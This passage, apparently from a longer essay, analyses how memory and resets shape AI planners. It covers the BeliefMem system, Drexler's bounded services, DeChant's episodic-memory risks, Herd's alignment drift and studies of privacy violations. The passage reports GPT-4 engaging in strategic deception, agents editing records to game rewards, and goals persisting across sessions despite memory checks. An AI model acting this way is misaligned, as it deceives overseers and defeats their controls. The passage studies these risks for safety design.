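Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a number from 0 to 1 for each. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, its number p becomes

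1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises 0.7 to 0.85. The agent sees the competing conclusions and their numbers when it looks something up.

BeliefMem scored 42.9 with GPT-4o on questions about long conversations, while the best competing memory system scored 39.7. On simulated household tasks with a Qwen3 model, BeliefMem succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time with all its stored experience and 59.9 per cent with half of it. The best competitor succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time, and an agent without memory 22.4 per cent. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a system that stored single conclusions.

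It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute. When Liao and colleagues replaced them with single conclusions, success on the household tasks fell to 28.7 per cent. But the competitor that reached 54.0 per cent also stores single conclusions, so the change must have weakened their system in another way too.

The numbers are also only a rough substitute for a belief state. Liao and colleagues say they are confidence scores from a language model, not calibrated probabilities, and the scores for competing conclusions need not add to 1. The formula also treats each piece of evidence as independent, so three timeouts from one brief outage count as three separate reasons to think the service has failed. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, however strong the evidence for it was.

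Conflicting evidence may also mean that the world has changed, which a note can show only if it records dates. *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) gives an example from a different kind of agent, whose memory places Sarah in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10. The agent looks in the kitchen if it trusts the newest fact. Trusting the fact it has used most often leads it to the living room, which is wrong if Sarah has just moved. Because the memory keeps both facts and their dates, the agent can choose between these rules when someone asks where Sarah is.

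## What removing memory from an AI planner changes

An operator can remove a planner's memory by erasing its stored data after each session. The effect depends on what the planner can observe when it restarts.

### Forty letters

Suppose an AI agent has to send a letter to each of 40 clients. It sends one letter per session, and the operator clears its memory after every session. Its instructions and the list of clients stay the same.

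If the agent can open a folder of sent letters, it sees the full state. In each session it picks a client who is not in the folder, and it finishes after 40 sessions, as fast as an agent that remembers everything. When a planner sees the whole state, knows what its actions do and maximises an expected discounted reward, removing its memory does not reduce its performance. The agent also still has its goal, which is in the instructions, and it can see its progress in the folder.

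Now suppose the agent can't open the folder, and nothing else it reads shows which letters it has sent. Every session looks the same, so it can do no better than pick a client at random. The average number of sessions until every client has a letter is

40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40) = 171

By then the agent has sent 131 duplicates, and it will keep sending letters because it can't tell that it has finished. Clearing its memory has made it much worse at its task, although its goal is the same.

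A six-bit note would fix this if the agent works through the list in order, because it only has to record a number from 0 to 40. In general, N writable bits that survive each reset give the agent up to 2ᴺ memory states. A note of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so the number of possible notes has 2,409 digits. The agent may use very few of them, but a reset that leaves such a note intact removes hardly any of the memory this task needs.

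A visible folder is not enough if the agent must also learn something, such as which of two versions of the letter gets more replies. If the operator clears the replies too, the agent is in the same position as the lever-puller without its records.

### What survives a reset

To apply these cases to a real system, one has to list everything that could carry information from one session to the next:

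| Where to look | What to list | Example with the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the agent reads, including instructions, files and search results | The folder of sent letters |
| Writable places | Anything the agent can change and later read | A note with the number sent |
| Clocks | Dates, session numbers and countdowns | The agent writes to client 12 in session 12 |
| Other agents | People and programs that remember and respond | A client replies, "You have already written to me" |
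| Weights | Any training on earlier runs | The developer retrains the model on the first 20 sessions |

The agent could finish in 40 sessions with a clock instead of a note. But a clock records only how much time has passed, so if session 12 crashes before sending the letter, client 12 never gets it.

Memory held by other agents is easy to overlook. Suppose a second program keeps the list and gives each session one name. Each session is then memoryless, but the two programs together have a complete record. Whether memory has been removed therefore depends on whether the second program counts as part of the planner.

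Some places on the list may not look like storage. The simulated robot arm, for example, stored information in the position of its joints. The list should also say when resets happen, because an agent that loses its memory at midnight still has all of it at 11 p.m.

If the list is complete, any two histories that leave the same information in every listed place must lead to the same probabilities of future behaviour. A reset guarantees much less if the list is incomplete.

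### Drexler on bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly argues that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, even if nobody understands how it works inside. His larger aim is to challenge the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with lasting goals. He instead describes a collection of AI services, each performing a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part.

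An operator can start a program for a task and stop it afterwards, whereas an organism has to exist continuously. Drexler writes that computational systems do not necessarily "accumulate state changes over time" or pursue anything beyond the task at hand. Because digital memory is a separate physical component, a designer can separate doing a task from learning across tasks.

One of Drexler's suggestions for preventing AI systems from colluding to deceive people is to apply "fixed (hence memory-free)" copies of a system to many problems, so that each copy makes a single decision without access to the history. But a fixed system can still have memory. The load–unload cart had a fixed table of actions, and one external bit gave it a memory. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah makes the related objection that a policy that has stopped learning might still plan while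 it runs if it can use external memory. Drexler's copies lack access to the history only if they cannot read what earlier copies wrote.

Drexler addresses lasting goals mainly by limiting the objective. If an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, effects that are far away or far in the future add nothing to the system's score, so the system has no reason to seek them. Drexler does not regard this as a complete answer. He acknowledges that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that a group of services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

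In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks what happens when the bounded task is to write a long-range plan. A service asked for a plan to cure cancer could return one that involves human extinction, and limiting the service's running time would not prevent this. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. Shah expects them to be easier to find and fix there, but admits being unable to say exactly why.

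A written plan is external memory. Even if the service keeps no memory of the plan after writing it, the goal persists for as long as someone else carries out the plan. Shah's answer therefore depends on people reading the plan before anyone acts on it. In Wei Dai's example, a builder in a hurry has removed the part of the system that makes plans readable.

### Goals supplied from outside

Drexler develops the idea for language models in a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*. In this model, people supply goals as prompts, and generative models respond with a variety of plans. Other systems criticise the plans and help choose among them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that holds its own goals and may defend them against change.

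The planner resembles the restarted builder, except that its goal comes from the prompt instead of a reward function. Each new planner pursues the same goal, through any number of resets, until the prompt changes.

One reply to Drexler's essay points out that a designer could also give a single agent time and budget limits. It also questions whether a system of many parts is easier to redirect. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change. Much as ants share a trail, memoryless planners might preserve a goal in shared files or in the prompts they write for one another.

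Another commenter proposes running AI systems in short sessions and clearing unneeded variables at the end of each. A separate check would make sure every input resembles the training data. The commenter gives the example of a self-driving car, which can forget the last second of driving and still continue its journey as long as its sensors show the road and something outside the session stores the destination.

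### DeChant's risks and principles

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues for controlling memory instead of removing it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as a trip to Paris, rather than general facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. DeChant expects it to make AI agents more capable and identifies four risks.

The first is deception. To keep up a complicated deception, an agent has to remember both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, engaged in "strategic deception" about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. This is weak evidence about memory of past events, because a scratchpad also gives a model room to reason.

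Privacy is the second risk. A household robot's memories could let one family member spy on another, and companies or governments could also want access to them.

The third risk is unpredictability, since nobody knows in advance what an agent will experience or how it will use the experience. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's apartment, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

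An agent that remembers its past understands its own situation better. This helps it do its tasks, but it could make a badly aligned agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it recognise safety checks.

A record of what an agent did also helps people supervise it, so DeChant does not conclude that agents should have no memory. Nobody can watch a capable agent all the time, and explaining why it did something requires knowing what it did. DeChant also points out that an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history is not public, so its memories are the easiest kind of information to withhold.

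DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Users should be able to separate the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

The fourth principle is meant to keep the record accurate. If an agent's reward depends on its own report of its performance, changing the record might be easier than doing better work. Toro Icarte and colleagues' buffers had a similar advantage, since they could hold only events that had happened.

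Many language-model agents break this rule by design. The model in Yu and colleagues' long-document tests, for example, kept rewriting its note, whereas an agent that followed the rule would need a growing log. Even an accurate log could be unsafe to act on. The robot remembered the sugar accurately but used that memory incorrectly.

### Herd on why memory will return

Developers may be unwilling to leave memory out. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia who cannot learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn about the common errors and special cases that other workers discover on the job. An agent without memory must also solve the same problem from scratch each time, and may fail on a later attempt.

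In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. By May 2026, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues had reported in *Remembering More, Risking More* that agents with memory were in use, with a single agent handling many separate tasks over weeks or months. This supports Herd's prediction that memory would spread, but it does not show how much the agents direct their own learning.

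Herd also claims that memory can change an agent's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want, even if nobody changes its instructions. Suppose a developer tells an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. If the agent later concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion, the same instructions will require different behaviour.

In the corridor problem, a new belief changed the agent's best move but not its goal, whereas in Herd's example the new belief changes what counts as success. A belief can have this effect when the goal is stated in words the agent has to interpret, but not when the goal is a fixed reward function like the builder's.

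Herd thinks it would be hard to block such learning without also blocking useful learning. The same memory can hold both a belief about who counts as a person and a note about where to file reports. Herd also expects that reflection could make an agent's values more coherent over time, which might be good or bad for alignment.

The evidence was thin when Herd wrote, consisting mainly of anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and about long conversations between models that ended in extreme statements. Herd had not tried to reproduce them. Some of the reported changes took place within a single long conversation, so clearing memory between sessions would not have prevented them. Herd suggests testing directly by giving agents existing memory systems, letting them form beliefs in text-based virtual worlds and seeing whether their values shift. The test would not require agents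 that are good at practical tasks.

Herd lists three ways to give a language model memory. A program can manage what stays in the context, retrieve stored text when it is relevant, or fine-tune the model, which changes its weights. An operator can undo the first two by deleting text, but undoing fine-tuning requires restoring an earlier copy of the weights.

Outsiders may not know which memory method a company uses. When ChatGPT began to draw on users' earlier conversations in 2025, the writer gwern, commenting on Herd's essay, had to infer the method from its behaviour. Its answers reflected a fact from another session either clearly or not at all. This suggested retrieval, since fine-tuning would have produced vaguer recall.

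### What resets can still buy

The most direct evidence on the benefits of removing memory comes from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who compared agents with and without it. They tested office assistants with eight kinds of memory, and agents that use software tools and keep notes in files. Nobody attacked the agents or planted false memories.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze copies of each agent's memory at different stages and gave every copy the same test requests, because counting violations over time would have been misleading. In one mailbox of 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose for agents with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. For the office assistants, the researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory broke a rule, the same model without memory did not, and the unsafe content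 came from something in the agent's memory.

The rate of such violations tended to rise as memory grew, for both kinds of agent. Shuffling the earlier interactions made little difference, so the rise was mainly due to the accumulated content. Many of the test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates do not measure how often violations occur in ordinary use. A random sample of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The measure also leaves out any violations that memory prevented.

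One benefit of a reset is that the agent keeps no private record of past interactions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes and later includes them in a reply to another patient. Clearing the notes prevents this only if the agent can't find the same details elsewhere, such as in the practice's own files. It also doesn't delete any copies that the company running the agent may keep.

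By definition, resets also limit learning during deployment, as long as nobody updates the weights in the meantime. The rising violation rates suggest that this limit can prevent real harm, but it also means the agent never improves with experience. Drexler describes a way to recover some of that improvement, using self-driving cars as the example. The developer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an upgrade and tests it before release, and each car changes only when the developer updates it.

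A known starting point makes an agent easier to test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of sessions. The chance that it completes 300 test sessions without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 300 clean sessions are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. This assumes that real sessions start the same way as the tests and involve similar requests.

Without resets, the first assumption fails, and the results of Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that this matters. An agent that passes every test with an empty memory may still do worse after months of use. If six bits survive each reset, there are 64 possible notes, and a tester could run 300 sessions from each, or 19,200 in all. With 8,000 bits, nobody can test every note. Even a perfect reset does not ensure that the second assumption holds, because the world outside the agent keeps changing.

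The last benefit is that people can read or delete what carries over. A note of 1,000 bytes holds about 170 words of English, which takes a minute to read, whereas 8,000 bits inside a neural network may mean nothing to a reader. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default, though this is advice, not a test result. Review works only if the note means the same to the agent as to its readers and nothing else carries over. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), an unwanted goal carried over between sessions in 71 per cent of runs with no safeguard, 34 per cent when a language model checked the memory, and 11 per cent when the memory tool was disabled but files remained.

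An operator can also remove memory selectively. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved before the agent responds. If the material looks risky, the system can drop it or have the agent answer without any memory. The monitor caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in held-out test requests, but those figures do not measure how often it raised false alarms.

### Other ways to limit a planner

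Clearing memory is only one way to restrict a planner. The five-course wall shows how the alternatives differ. The table gives the builder's best action after each change:

| Change | No courses standing | Three courses standing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear its memory after every step | Lay | Lay |
| Remove the reward | No preference | No preference |
| Pay for the third course instead of the fifth | Lay | No preference |
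| Count only rewards in the next three steps | No preference | Lay |
| Hide the height of the wall | Lay | Lay |

Of these, only changing the reward acts on the goal itself. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and try to build a system with no goals of its own. They divide agency into what a system can do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They want to limit the first two and keep the third, which includes memory. This is almost the reverse of removing a planner's memory and leaving its goal in place.

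One component of their system proposes explanations and another estimates probabilities. In training, the estimator gets feedback on whether its predictions are accurate, but never on whether they lead to good or bad results. If a prediction affects the event it is about, the estimator might learn to give answers that make themselves come true. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, but they say that ensuring that these estimates are accurate is still an open problem. LawZero announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor of this kind in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026).

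In MDP terms, a predictor supplies the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) but no reward r(s, a), so it has no basis for ranking actions. Anyone who adds a reward can put it and the transition probabilities into the Bellman equation and get a planner. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that the software around a predictor can easily give it goals, and they would restrict who can use the system and what users can ask.

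Shortening a planner's horizon may not prevent long projects. The builder that looks only three steps ahead has no reason to start a wall, but it will finish one that already has two courses. If each planner in a series breaks ties by laying a course, the first two will lay those courses and the others will complete the wall. A short horizon prevents long projects only when the early steps bring no reward of their own, because if every course earns a reward, even a planner that looks one step ahead will build the whole wall.

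Hiding the height makes no difference at first, because laying is the right action at every height below five, but the builder can't tell when to stop. In other tasks, limiting what a planner observes can make it perform much worse, as happened with the agent that couldn't open the folder of letters. Drexler recommends giving each system only the information relevant to its task, which avoids this problem if the designer knows what is relevant.

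Limiting what the planner can write removes external memory only when its records are separate from its work. An operator can take away the letter-writer's note and still let it send letters. But the builder's record is the wall itself, so the operator can't prevent that record without stopping the building.
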